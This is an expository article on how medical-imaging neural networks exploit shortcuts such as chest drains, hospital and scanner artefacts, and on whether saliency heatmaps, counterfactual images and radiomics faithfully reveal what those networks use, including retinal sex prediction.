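*Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) reports that performance at detecting pneumothorax fell on two public collections, from Stanford and the NIH, when the researchers excluded X-rays with chest drains. This is consistent with networks using the drains as a shortcut, but doctors are also more likely to drain a large pneumothorax than a small one. Excluding drained patients therefore leaves a higher share of small ones, which are harder to detect, and this would lower a network's score even if it had never used the drains. A better comparison would match patients with and without drains by the size of the pneumothorax.

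DeGrave and colleagues warn that a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam could also work as shortcuts in external validation, because networks can detect both at new hospitals. But a shortcut inflates the external score only if it is linked with the disease in the same direction there. According to their counts, the beam came from the front in 58 per cent of the X-rays in Valencia's COVID-19 collection and 5 per cent of the comparison images. In their other dataset, it came from the front in 26 per cent of the COVID-19 X-rays and 40 per cent of the comparison images. If a network learned to use the direction of the beam in one dataset, that would make its predictions worse in the other, so this shortcut would have added to the fall in AUC instead of hiding it.

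If a network performs worse at a new hospital, that doesn't prove it used an artefact, because the patients or the definition of the disease may differ. Zech and colleagues point out that a network can even perform better at a new hospital if the labels at its own hospital are full of errors and those at the new one are reliable.

### Keeping the scanner and settings the same

Researchers can also compare only images taken in the same way. If a signal disappears when the machine, view and exposure are all the same, it probably came from one of them, but if it persists, those settings can't be its main source. Burns and colleagues applied this test to X-rays from one machine model at a fixed voltage and found that race prediction remained almost perfect.

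Testing a network within one hospital isn't enough to show whether a signal is a sign of disease or an artefact. At Mount Sinai, Zech and colleagues trained a network to tell whether a portable X-ray came from an inpatient ward or the emergency department, and it was right for all 6,254 test images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1 per cent) than in the emergency department (32.8 per cent), so a network could use the department as a shortcut for predicting pneumonia. The researchers noticed only later, when they looked through the images themselves, that the two departments used machines from different manufacturers and that the emergency department's files had their greys reversed, with air appearing white.

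The method works only for settings that somebody has recorded. It can also discard real evidence. If the sickest patients all go to one portable machine, restricting a study to another machine removes the strongest cases, which may weaken the signal even if it is a real sign of disease.

Researchers can avoid part of the problem when they collect the images. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and Janizek recommend that every institution in a study supply both positive and negative cases. The proportion of positive cases at each institution matters too. Mount Sinai and the NIH both supplied X-rays with and without pneumonia, but the network could still benefit from recognising the hospital.

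### Beer, beans and knees

If a network can predict something that an image shouldn't reveal, the images contain clues that could also mislead a network trained to find disease. An outcome chosen to test for such clues is called a negative control. Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer* reports that Brandon Hill and his colleagues at Dartmouth trained networks on more than 25,000 knee X-rays from a large American study of arthritis. The networks achieved an AUC of 0.73 in predicting whether patients avoided beer, and 0.63 for refried beans.

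Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* calls the accuracy surprising, but these figures are AUCs, not percentages of correct answers.

The clinic may account for much of this. Koback, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis*, found that a network could identify the clinical centre where a knee X-ray was taken more than 95 per cent of the time. If 70 per cent of patients at one clinic avoided beer and 30 per cent did at another of the same size, a network that recognised only the clinic would predict beer avoidance with an AUC of 0.70. Removing one clue may not help much, because others remain. Dartmouth Health reports that the team's attempts to remove such influences were only marginally successful, and that a network could also predict the year an X-ray was taken.

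An implausible outcome can be related to the body. Men and women differ in how much beer they drink and in the size of their knees, so part of the 0.73 might come from the patient's anatomy, even though beer leaves no mark on the knee. The result still undermines any claim that the network found an effect of beer.

Negative controls are most informative when they vary between hospitals and machines about as much as the disease does. If a control outcome is equally common at every clinic, a network can't predict it by recognising the clinic, and the test will miss the problem. A positive result shows only that the images contain shortcuts, not that a particular diagnostic network uses them.

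### Editing the suspected feature

The most direct evidence that a network uses a feature comes from changing only that feature in an image and measuring the effect on the network's score. Winkler's group did this with real ink, and DeGrave and colleagues did it by editing images on a computer. Computer edits need a control, such as the random patches.

The method works only if researchers already suspect a particular feature. They can swap a visible letter, but they can't cut out a faint pattern that nobody has described. They can instead cover whole regions of the image and test whether the network still works without the part that should matter. *Mask of Truth* reports clear evidence of shortcuts when its researchers did this with chest X-rays. Their comparison of scores gave no sign of a shortcut with photographs of the retina, which are used to detect the eye disease glaucoma.

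That result doesn't rule out the possibility that the glaucoma network relies on an artefact. As the paper points out, a network may depend on the correct region but the wrong feature within it. For example, a difference in colour between two cameras would appear across the whole photograph, including the optic nerve, where doctors look for glaucoma, so covering the rest of the photograph would not remove it.

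Editing an image can show that a network uses a feature, but not whether the feature is a sign of disease. If removing a faint texture from the lungs in an image lowers the network's pneumonia score, the network uses that texture. Finding out whether pneumonia causes the texture takes evidence from outside the image, such as a tissue sample from the same part of the lung.

### Following patients over time

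In a prospective study, researchers finalise the network, score new patients as they arrive, and wait to see who becomes ill. The developers can't adjust the network to fit the outcomes, and the study uses the machines and patients that the network would be used with in practice. This is the best test of whether the score predicts disease in the population studied.

A score can seem to predict disease only because doctors examine high-scoring patients more closely than the rest. Suppose 10 of 1,000 women with high scores have a hidden cancer, and so do 10 of 1,000 women with low scores. If doctors give the first group extra scans and find 8 of its cancers, but find only 4 in the second, women with high scores will seem twice as likely to have cancer, even though the risk is the same in both groups. Researchers can prevent this by hiding the scores from doctors or giving every patient the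 same tests.

Even if a score predicts cancer well for several years, we still don't know why it works. If a hospital sends its high-risk patients to a particular scanner, a network that recognises the scanner will predict cancer correctly until the hospital replaces that scanner. A prospective study therefore needs to be combined with one of the other tests, such as comparing patients scanned on the same machine.

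### Automatic tests for shortcuts

Software can run some of these checks automatically. *ShortKit-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) combines more than 20 detection methods in one free program. Most search a network's embeddings for traces of a characteristic such as sex, age or race. The researchers tested 12 methods on artificial embeddings in which they had planted differences of known size between two groups.

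Three of the methods reported a difference every time, even when there was none. Four others never did, because they need information that the artificial data lacked. The researchers recommend trusting the result only when several methods agree, and their rule of at least 7 out of 12 produced no false alarms. Since three methods always report a difference and four never do, the rule in effect requires four of the remaining five to report one. It would miss a weak signal, because only five of the 12 methods reported the smallest planted difference.

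After the three unreliable methods were excluded, between two and five of the remaining ten detected sex, age or race in real chest X-rays from Stanford and Boston, depending on the network. For each network, exactly the same methods responded to age as to race. Cajas and colleagues regard this match as a limitation of reducing each result to a yes or no.

The tests on artificial data make the program a reasonable first check, provided that users ignore the three methods that always raise an alarm. But it mainly measures whether embeddings contain information about a characteristic. As with race, that doesn't show that the network uses the information for a diagnosis. The user also has to supply the characteristic, so a hospital that never recorded which machine took each X-ray couldn't use the program to check for a scanner artefact.

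## Do heatmaps show what a network used?

Researchers can edit a feature out of an image only if they already suspect that the network uses it. Heatmaps, also called saliency maps, seem to show which features to suspect. A map that marks a lesion may or may not show that the network recognised the lesion, depending on how the software calculates the map.

### The input gradient

The procedure that adjusts a network's weights during training can also work out how a slight change to each pixel would alter the score. If S is the network's score for a disease and x<sub>ij</sub> is the brightness of the pixel in row i and column j, the value of the heatmap at that pixel is

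$$M_{ij} = \left|\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_{ij}}\right|$$

Hegazy points out in *Deep Learning Interpretability* that a pixel's gradient measures how sensitive the score is to that pixel, not how much of the score the pixel accounts for. If a network calculates the score S = 2x₁ + x₂ from a two-pixel image, the gradients are 2 and 1 for every image. When x₁ is 0 and x₂ is 5, the second pixel supplies the entire score, but the heatmap marks the first as twice as important.

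A method called Integrated Gradients corrects this. It averages each pixel's gradient along a path from a blank image, usually black, to the real one, then multiplies that average by the pixel's difference from the blank. In the example, the two pixels get 0 and 5, which add up to the score. But if the blank image is black, black pixels always get 0, even if the network used them. This is a problem for a pneumothorax, which shows up as a dark area.

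Gradient maps also tend to look speckled, because the gradients of a deep network can differ sharply between nearly identical images. SmoothGrad adds random noise to several copies of the image and averages their maps. Guided backpropagation discards negative values as it works back through the layers, which gives crisp maps that resemble line drawings.

### Grad-CAM and its five-centimetre cells

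Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, used the feature maps of the last convolutional layer instead of the pixels. Their method first gives each feature map a weight:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}$$

Here c is the diagnosis, y<sup>c</sup> is the network's score for it before conversion to a probability, A<sup>k</sup> is the feature map numbered k, A<sup>k</sup><sub>ij</sub> is its value in row i and column j, and Z is the number of positions in the map. The weight α is therefore the average effect on the score of a slight increase in that feature map. The heatmap L is the weighted sum of all the feature maps, with negative results replaced by zero:

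$$L^c = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

Take two feature maps with weights of 0.5 and −1:

$$
0.5\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix} - 1\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\3&0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2&0\\-3&0\end{pmatrix} \;\rightarrow\; \begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}
$$

Grad-CAM leaves out evidence against a diagnosis, so the heatmap marks only the top left corner, even though the bottom left had a larger effect in the opposite direction.

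If the network averages its last feature maps and adds them up with fixed weights, the values before the final step are each position's exact contribution to the score, apart from any constant. If more layers follow, these values only approximate those contributions.

Grad-CAM maps are only as detailed as the layer they come from. Many standard networks reduce a 224 by 224 image to feature maps of 7 by 7. On an X-ray that covers 35 centimetres of chest, each cell is 5 centimetres wide and covers 1,024 pixels. A nodule 16 pixels across fills a quarter of one cell. Software then smooths the cells into blobs, which makes the map look more precise than it is. Larger images or different network designs give somewhat finer maps. Selvaraju and colleagues used networks with 14 by 14 cells, each of which would be 2.5 centimetres wide on the same chest.

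The value of a heatmap cell over the lung may come partly from something outside the lung, because values in a network's late layers depend on a wide area of the image.

### Where, but not what

A heatmap shows where in an image a network found its evidence but not what that evidence was, so even a perfect heatmap couldn't settle whether the network sees what a doctor sees. If a heatmap marks the lower left lung, the network may have responded to the shadow of a mass, the mass's edge, a faint texture that no radiologist knows, or noise from a particular scanner that shows up best in that part of the image. All four would produce much the same map.

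When a feature is diffuse, even the location a heatmap highlights is misleading. If a scanner's processing adds evidence evenly across the image, each of the heatmap's 49 cells accounts for about 2 per cent of the score, and an accurate map would be one flat colour. But if the values vary by chance between 1.9 and 2.2 per cent, and the software stretches the colours to run from the lowest value to the highest, a few cells turn bright red even though they barely differ from the rest. A similar effect may explain why networks could still predict race, with AUCs of at least 0.67, after Gichoya and colleagues hid the regions that heatmaps highlighted.

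### Plausible maps and faithful maps

People judge heatmaps by two standards and often mix them up. A map is plausible if it agrees with what a doctor would mark. It is faithful, according to *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), if it identifies all the regions that substantially influence the output and no others. (Even this definition falters with an evenly spread feature, because no single region need have a substantial influence.)

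In *MedicalPatchNet*, Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues (2025) imagine a network that detects fractures. Every training X-ray with a fracture is marked "R" and every other one "L", and the network relies entirely on these letters. One heatmap method correctly highlights the letters, while another highlights bones at random. Judged against a doctor's outlines of the fractures, the random method scores higher because it sometimes hits a fracture by luck and the correct one never does.

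When a network uses odd features, a faithful heatmap should differ from the areas a doctor would mark. Poor agreement is therefore hard to interpret. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* explains that the fault may lie with the network, the heatmap method or both. In the researchers' "nightmare scenario", somebody rejects a sound network because of a bad heatmap. The imaginary fracture detector shows the opposite danger, that a bad heatmap can make an unsound network look sound.

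Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph of a dog and a cat, too slightly for a person to notice, until their network gave a probability above 0.9999 that it showed an airliner. The Grad-CAM map for "cat" still marked the cat, which they count as robustness. The map is plausible, and the cat may still have raised the score for "cat" a little. But the map marks the cat whether the network recognises it or all but rules it out, so it doesn't help explain the mistake.

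### Agreement with doctors' outlines

Most evaluations test plausibility because they can compare heatmaps with doctors' outlines but not with a network's true reasons. For the chest X-ray benchmark, two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding, and other radiologists outlined the same findings to measure how well people agree. The researchers compared the heatmaps and the second group of radiologists with the first set of outlines, using overlap and hit rate. Overlap is the shared area divided by the combined area. Hit rate is the share of cases in which the heatmap's highest point, or the point a radiologist picked, fell inside the outline.

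Grad-CAM was generally the best of seven methods, but on average its overlap was 26.6 per cent lower than the radiologists' and its hit rate 29.4 per cent lower. The gap in overlap was widest for lung lesions, at 76.2 per cent. For consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung, Grad-CAM beat the radiologists by 56.1 per cent. These areas are often large and blurry, which suits a coarse map, and radiologists don't agree well about where they end.

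The oddest result is for support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, which are bright and have sharp edges. The networks detected them with an AUC of 0.969, but the map's highest point landed on a device only 35.7 per cent of the time. We can't tell from the outlines whether the map was wrong about where the networks found their evidence or the networks were inferring the device from something else, perhaps the look of an X-ray taken at the bedside.

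The coarseness of a heatmap can by itself change how closely a network seems to match doctors. In *Inconsistency between Human Observation and Deep Learning Models*, three networks diagnosed drowning from CT scans of the dead, and their heatmaps had median overlaps of 0.48, 0.34 and 0.14 with areas that doctors had marked. The heatmap with the lowest score covered everything the doctors had marked and much more.

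In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) compared heatmaps with one fixed map, which they made by averaging all the doctors' outlines in their training and validation images. They used the same map for every patient, and it contains no information about the patient or the network. The table gives scores from 0 to 1, which are high when a map's brightest pixels cover the doctor's outline and little else.

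| Map | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed average of the outlines | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Best of eight heatmap methods (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Worst of eight heatmap methods | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

Only XRAI, which builds its map from whole regions of the image instead of single pixels, did significantly better than the fixed map. Knowing where a disease usually appears is enough to score fairly well, much as a plain outline of the lungs matched radiologists' eye movements. Arun and colleagues recommend that anyone who wants to locate a disease train a network to do so. That is sensible, but such a network can't be used to explain how another network made its diagnosis, which was the original purpose.

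### Randomising the weights

A test of whether a heatmap is faithful to a network has to involve the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and made a new heatmap at each stage. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so if its heatmap looks like the trained network's, the heatmap can't be showing what the trained network learned.

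In a second test, they shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of them. Such a network does no better than chance on new images. They argue that if someone assigned diagnoses to CT scans at random and the explanations stayed the same, those explanations did not depend on the link between scan and diagnosis.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation, and its combination with Grad-CAM, hardly changed when the weights were randomised. Their maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without any training. Integrated Gradients fell in between. Its map still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks of layers had been randomised, although the pattern of positive and negative values was no longer related to the original. A person looking at the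 map would probably not have noticed anything wrong. Arun and colleagues cite a study in which eye specialists rated guided backpropagation highly as an explanation.

The results differed on chest X-rays. Arun and colleagues counted a method as passing if randomising the network changed the method's heatmap at least as much as switching to another patient's X-ray did. Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation passed for both pneumothorax and pneumonia. Five of the eight methods failed for pneumothorax, and two failed for pneumonia.

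XRAI, the method that agreed best with doctors, failed for both diseases. But training did affect its maps, because in the same study XRAI located both diseases significantly better with trained weights than with random ones. Arun and colleagues therefore go too far when they infer that the maps don't depend on what the network learned. XRAI builds its maps from regions of the image, and the boundaries of those regions may have kept the maps similar with trained and random weights.

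*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) offers a broader reason for the conflicting verdicts: the outcome depends on the images and the task. Its researchers built images containing several objects, only one of which determined the label. On these images, plain gradients and guided backpropagation both marked the right object, and both gave clearly different maps for an untrained network. So a method can fail the test on one set of images and pass it on another. Passing also doesn't show that a method is accurate, because its maps can change with the weights and still mark the wrong places.

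Arun and colleagues also trained the same network design twice and compared the two sets of maps, on a scale where 1 means identical. For pneumothorax, the similarity ranged from 0.176 for SmoothGrad to 0.643 for XRAI. Two copies of a network trained to outline the disease reached 0.976. Retrained copies of a network can rely on different features, as D'Amour and colleagues' experiments suggest, and faithful maps of them should then differ. Low repeatability therefore counts against a method only if the copies work the same way, which nobody had established. A doctor would still reasonably be uneasy about an explanation that changes when the developer retrains the software.

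### Removing the marked pixels

A more direct test removes the parts of the image that a heatmap marks and measures how far the network's score falls. Selvaraju and colleagues covered one patch at a time in 2,510 everyday photographs and compared the changes in score with their heatmaps. The rank correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation. They conclude that Grad-CAM is more faithful than the earlier methods, and by this measure it is, but its correlation is still weak.

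Covering part of a lung image with a black square may change the network's score because the training images had no such squares, not because of what the square hides. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* reviews attempts to solve this problem. Sara Hooker and colleagues removed the marked pixels from the training images too and retrained the network. Several heatmap methods then did little better than a random choice of pixels. But retraining produces a new network, so the test shows whether the remaining pixels contain enough information, not which pixels the original network used. A later method, ROAD, keeps the original network and fills the gaps with values estimated from neighbouring pixels. For vision transformers, *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* recommends leaving the removed patches out of the self-attention step, which medical researchers seldom do yet.

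Filling in a region from its surroundings removes a nodule. It works badly for a slight brightening of the whole lung, because the surroundings are brighter too and the filled region keeps the signal. The test is therefore weakest for features spread across the lung, which heatmaps already show worst.

In *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?*, Jaheen (2026) measured plausibility and faithfulness on the same maps, using 1,345 mammogram views with cancer and three convolutional networks. The highest point of the Grad-CAM map was on or within 5 millimetres of the cancer in 58 per cent of views of fattier breasts and 44 per cent of views of dense ones, where white tissue can hide a tumour. To test faithfulness, Jaheen used ROAD to remove pixels in two orders, one starting with the most strongly marked and the other with the least. Starting with the most strongly marked lowered the score more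 in 94 to 99 per cent of views, depending on the heatmap method.

So the Grad-CAM maps pointed away from the cancer about half the time, yet nearly always contained some true information about the network. They may contain very little, since a map passes the test if it is even slightly better than its own reverse.

Jaheen then filled in the cancer itself and compared the effect with filling in areas of the same shape elsewhere in the breast. The networks relied less on the cancer when the breast was dense. The maps therefore probably located cancers less well in dense breasts partly because they accurately showed what the networks were using. Another large part of the difference arose because cancers in dense breasts were more often clusters of calcium specks, which the maps located less well in any breast. The images were all digitised films from one collection, so newer mammograms might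 give different figures.

Some heatmaps pass even when the tests are combined. *Attention Without Grounding* (2026) required a map to overlap a doctor's box better than it overlapped shifted or random boxes, to agree with detailed outlines, and to mark patches that changed the output when covered. It tested medical vision-language models, which answer written questions about images, and every one failed at least one test. The ordinary chest X-ray classifiers passed all three, so their maps marked places that affected the output and made sense to a radiologist.

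### Finding gross errors

Most of these objections don't apply to a more modest use of heatmaps, which is to help find bias in the training data. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses using 250 pictures of each from an image search. It did well on similar pictures but classified only 82 per cent of a separate test set correctly. Grad-CAM maps marked faces and hair because 78 per cent of the doctors in the training pictures were men and 93 per cent of the nurses were women. Accuracy rose to 90 per cent after the researchers added female doctors and male nurses while keeping the number of pictures the same.

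Here the heatmap only suggested a cause. The count made that cause credible, and the retrained network confirmed it. DeGrave and colleagues worked in the same order. A heatmap drew their attention to the lettering on COVID-19 X-rays, and they then swapped the letters.

In medicine, heatmaps give the clearest warning when they highlight areas where no disease could be. *Decision processes in 3D structural MRI schizophrenia classification evaluated with saliency maps* describes seven networks that detected schizophrenia from brain scans with AUCs between 0.75 and 0.85. According to their Grad-CAM maps, some relied mainly on areas outside the brain, where the AUCs alone would have given no one a reason to look.

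A heatmap mark outside the body is a good reason to investigate, even if the map later turns out to be wrong. A mark on the right organ is only weak reassurance, because a scanner artefact can lie there too. Heatmaps also don't necessarily help doctors read scans. Arun and colleagues cite a study in which adding a heatmap to the network's prediction brought no improvement over the prediction alone.

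### Adding up the patches

Some researchers reply that the trouble comes from explaining a network after the fact, and that it is better to build one whose calculation can be read off directly. MedicalPatchNet cuts a chest X-ray of 512 by 512 pixels into 64 square patches and runs the same convolutional network on each one separately. If z<sub>i</sub> is the score of patch i for some disease, the score for the image is the plain average, which a standard function σ converts to a probability:

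$$\hat{y} = \sigma\Big(\frac{1}{64}\sum_{i=1}^{64} z_i\Big)$$

If 60 patches score −1 and four score 31, the average is (−60 + 124)/64 = 1, and the probability is 73 per cent. The heatmap shows all 64 scores, including those against the diagnosis. Patches affect the result only through these scores, so the map is faithful by construction at the level of patches.

Wienholt and colleagues used 223,414 X-rays from Stanford to train a network that never sees the whole image. They compared it with an ordinary network of the same underlying design, explained with Grad-CAM, and tested the heatmaps against the outlines from the chest X-ray benchmark.

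| | MedicalPatchNet | Ordinary network with Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|
| AUC, ten findings with outlines | 0.907 | 0.908 |
| AUC, all 14 labels | 0.902 | 0.911 |
| Hit rate | 0.485 | 0.376 |
| Overlap, correct detections only | 0.164 | 0.227 |
| Overlap, with false alarms and misses | 0.056 | 0.052 |

Accuracy falls only slightly on average, but noticeably for pneumonia. MedicalPatchNet's localisation is less impressive than its hit rate suggests. A radiologist's hit rate was 0.814, and Grad-CAM overlapped the outlines better whenever the diagnosis was correct. The two columns also describe different networks. MedicalPatchNet may hit the disease more often because its map better shows what the network used, or because cutting up the image made the network rely more on the disease. Wienholt and colleagues' own argument about the fracture detector also implies that hitting a doctor's outline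 doesn't measure how well a map shows what the network used.

In a more convincing example, the ordinary network and MedicalPatchNet both reported a pneumothorax in a patient who didn't have one. All the heatmaps highlighted a chest tube, a known shortcut for this diagnosis, and the patch scores showed its course most clearly.

The design has not spread to every kind of network, but similar ideas exist for transformers. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) presents a transformer with patch-level maps. These maps changed greatly when the researchers randomised the network's weights, as faithful maps should.

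Each MedicalPatchNet patch covers about 4.4 centimetres of a chest 35 centimetres wide, only slightly less than a Grad-CAM cell. Wienholt and colleagues can smooth the map by shifting the image slightly and averaging the results, which takes up to 4,096 runs per X-ray, but every score still refers to a whole patch. They acknowledge that what the network responded to inside the patch remains unknown. They also note that the design can't combine distant signs, such as an enlarged heart and cloudy areas in both lungs, which together suggest congestion.

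Features spread across the whole image also remain a problem. Suppose a manufacturer's image processing raises the score of every patch by 0.5. The average score also rises by 0.5, enough to move a probability from 50 to 62 per cent. The heatmap correctly shows this as a slight reddening of the entire X-ray, but a radiologist would not know what caused it.

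## Which methods can describe a feature that has no medical name?

A heatmap shows a location, but a doctor who looks there still has to know what to look for. Other methods try to describe the feature itself by drawing it, measuring it or isolating it inside the network. Photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, are a good test case because networks can predict a patient's sex from them, which eye specialists had never learned to do.

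### Predicting sex from the retina

Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, trained networks on photographs from 284,335 patients. The networks predicted sex with an AUC of 0.97, both for 12,026 volunteers in a British health study and for 999 patients from an American screening service for diabetic eye disease. Both programmes had also supplied the training data, so this was not external validation.

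Three years later, *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* (Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues, 2020) pointed out that nobody had replicated the result. Another team has since reached 0.93 with photographs from the British study. *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography* (Munk, Kurmann and colleagues, 2021) used a more varied group of hospital patients and reported 0.80 with photographs and 0.90 with optical coherence tomography, which scans the retina in depth. The effect is real, but its size depends on the patients and the type of image.

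Poplin and colleagues' heatmaps for predicting sex mostly marked the optic disc, the pale spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye. The team made these maps with separately trained networks that were smaller and less accurate, so the maps may not describe the networks that scored 0.97.

### From a network's pictures to measurements

In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023) used a network's pictures only as a source of ideas, which they then tested on real eyes. Their network, trained and tested on 4,746 photographs of healthy eyes, had AUCs of 0.66 and 0.73 on two test sets. Poplin and colleagues' network had an AUC of 0.97, probably because they had about 540 times as many training images.

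To get the network to draw what it responds to, they started with a photograph x and repeatedly changed its pixels to raise the score S for "male" or "female":

$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\,\frac{\partial S}{\partial x}$$

Here η sets the size of each change. The researchers blurred the image slightly after every ten changes to discourage meaningless speckle. The "male" images gained thick tubes resembling blood vessels and a sharper optic disc, while the disc faded in the "female" images. *Artificial intelligence as a gateway to scientific discovery*, an earlier version of the paper, also describes a dark ring around the disc in the "male" images.

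They used these pictures to derive 14 differences that software could measure. They tested all 14 on 100 new photographs, then retested nine on another 400 and confirmed five. The table gives these five and two that failed. An effect size is the difference between the male and female averages divided by the standard deviation.

| Measurement | Effect size, 100 photographs | Effect size, 400 photographs | Confirmed |
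|---|---|---|---|
| Branching points of vessels | 0.98 | 0.30 | yes |
| Number of vessel branches | 1.07 | 0.27 | yes |
| Darkness of the ring around the disc | 0.35 | 0.24 | yes |
| Total length of vessels | 0.79 | 0.21 | yes |
| Vessel area, upper quarter nearest the temple | 0.61 | 0.19 | yes |
| Size of the optic disc | 0.71 | 0.12 | no |
| Vessel area, whole retina | 0.59 | 0.01 | no |

All the effects shrank in the second test, which is expected after picking the largest differences from a small sample. Without that test, Delavari and colleagues would have reported several differences that don't exist or are much smaller than they looked. The results for vessel length and the upper quarter only just passed the second test. The 400 photographs came from 297 patients, and treating two eyes of one person as independent makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The results for branching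 and the dark ring are stronger than those for vessel length and the upper quarter.

### Can people learn the signs?

Delavari and colleagues then tested 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of retinal photographs. In each trial, participants saw one male and one female eye and picked the male one. They judged 100 pairs, had about 15 minutes of training, and judged 100 more. The training was a short presentation on the new signs, plus 50 practice pairs with the correct answers.

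The ophthalmologists improved from 51.6 to 65.9 per cent correct and the others from 52.0 to 66.2 per cent, so years of examining retinas made no difference. Delavari and colleagues compare this to research on sexing day-old chicks. Professionals take years to learn that skill, but beginners picked it up quickly once someone pointed out a simple distinguishing feature.

At least some of the difference between male and female eyes was therefore visible, but doctors weren't using it. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* (2025) states that ophthalmologists cannot detect sex above chance, which is true only of those without this training. Nobody had noticed the ring because it is darker in men by an average of only about 3 grey levels out of 256, while eyes of the same sex typically vary by 14.

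Since every trial paired a male eye with a female one, the percentage correct is comparable to an AUC. The participants' 0.66 is close to the network's 0.66 and 0.73, and Delavari and colleagues suggest that people may have adopted everything the network had learned. Equal scores don't show that. If several independent measurements have effect sizes d<sub>k</sub> and follow bell curves, then together they give

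$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k d_k^2}\right)$$

where Φ is the same bell-curve function as in the calculation for race. The best single sign has an AUC of 0.58, and all five together would have 0.65. The real figure must be lower, because three of the five measure much the same thing. Participants did slightly better than that. They may have judged the vessels more skilfully than the software, or the test pairs may have shown larger differences. They may also have learned something else from the 50 practice pairs, which nobody has put into words. A group that practised without hearing the description would have helped to settle this, but the study had none.

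### Counterfactual images

A counterfactual image is meant to be a realistic version of a patient's eye photograph, altered just enough to change the network's answer. Changing pixels directly tends to produce pictures that don't look like real eyes, so researchers add a generator, a program trained to produce realistic photographs.

In *Generating Realistic Counterfactuals for Retinal Fundus and OCT Images using Diffusion Models* (2023), Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues used diffusion models to generate counterfactual retinal images for networks that detect eye diseases.

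1. They trained a diffusion model, a generator that learns to remove random noise from images step by step.
2. They took a patient's photograph and added noise, going halfway to the point where nothing of the photograph would remain.
3. They let the generator remove the noise, but at every step they nudged the image towards the chosen diagnosis and back towards the original photograph.

The nudge is

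$$\Gamma = \lambda_c \frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert} - \lambda_d \frac{q}{\lVert q\rVert}$$

where g is the change to the image that most increases the network's score for the chosen diagnosis, q is the change that takes it furthest from the original, and the two λs set the balance between them. The result is a pair of pictures, such as a patient's healthy eye and the same eye with diabetic damage. Eye doctors and AI specialists had to pick the artificial image from a group, and could not reliably tell the new counterfactuals from real photographs. This shows that the pictures are realistic, but a realistic picture may still misrepresent what the network used.

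The difficulty is that an ordinary network can change its answer after alterations that people hardly notice, so its counterfactuals may look just like the originals. Ilanchezian and colleagues therefore brought in a second network, trained to resist such alterations. It is less accurate, but its gradients draw recognisable signs of disease. If the two networks' preferred changes point in very different directions, the method takes a direction 30 degrees away from the ordinary network's:

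$$\cos 30^\circ\,\hat g + \sin 30^\circ\,\hat r \approx 0.87\,\hat g + 0.5\,\hat r$$

Here ĝ is the ordinary network's direction and r̂ is the part of the second network's direction perpendicular to ĝ, both scaled to length 1. A small step along r̂ has almost no effect on the ordinary network's score.

But r̂ may be the part people see. Suppose ĝ is a faint pattern spread evenly over the 150,000 numbers of a colour photograph, while r̂ is a spot of 10 by 10 pixels, or 300 numbers. Each number in the spot changes about 13 times as much as each number in the faint pattern. A doctor comparing the two photographs would describe the spot, although the faint pattern changed the network's answer.

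This matters much more for a feature that nobody recognises than for diabetic eye disease, where the network probably uses visible lesions. Other generators have similar faults. Ilanchezian and colleagues mention an earlier one whose pictures showed signs of swelling in the retina before the network changed its decision. Another method covered lesions with unnatural blood vessels to make an eye look healthy, which is a reason to distrust the vessels in the "male" pictures until somebody has measured real ones. Murtaza warns that a generator with too few constraints may add changes irrelevant to the diagnosis.

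Researchers can check for such a substitution by copying only the change they can see into the original photograph. Suppose a counterfactual image raises the score from 0.20 to 0.90, and the only visible difference is a dark ring. If adding the ring alone raises the score to just 0.25, it accounts for about 8 per cent of the change in log-odds. The rest must come from other changes in the image, or from the ring combined with them.

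### Matching a network to measured statistics

Radiomics describes part of a scan with a long list of statistics on its shape, brightness and texture. One texture statistic, contrast, is the average squared difference between neighbouring pixels:

$$\text{contrast} = \sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,p(i,j)$$

where p(i, j) is the share of neighbouring pairs with the greys i and j. A row of pixels with the greys 1, 1, 2 and 4 has differences of 0, 1 and 2, so its contrast is (0 + 1 + 4)/3, or about 1.7. If such a statistic rises and falls with the network's score over many patients, it may describe what the network uses. The advantage over a picture is that anyone can compute the same number from a new image.

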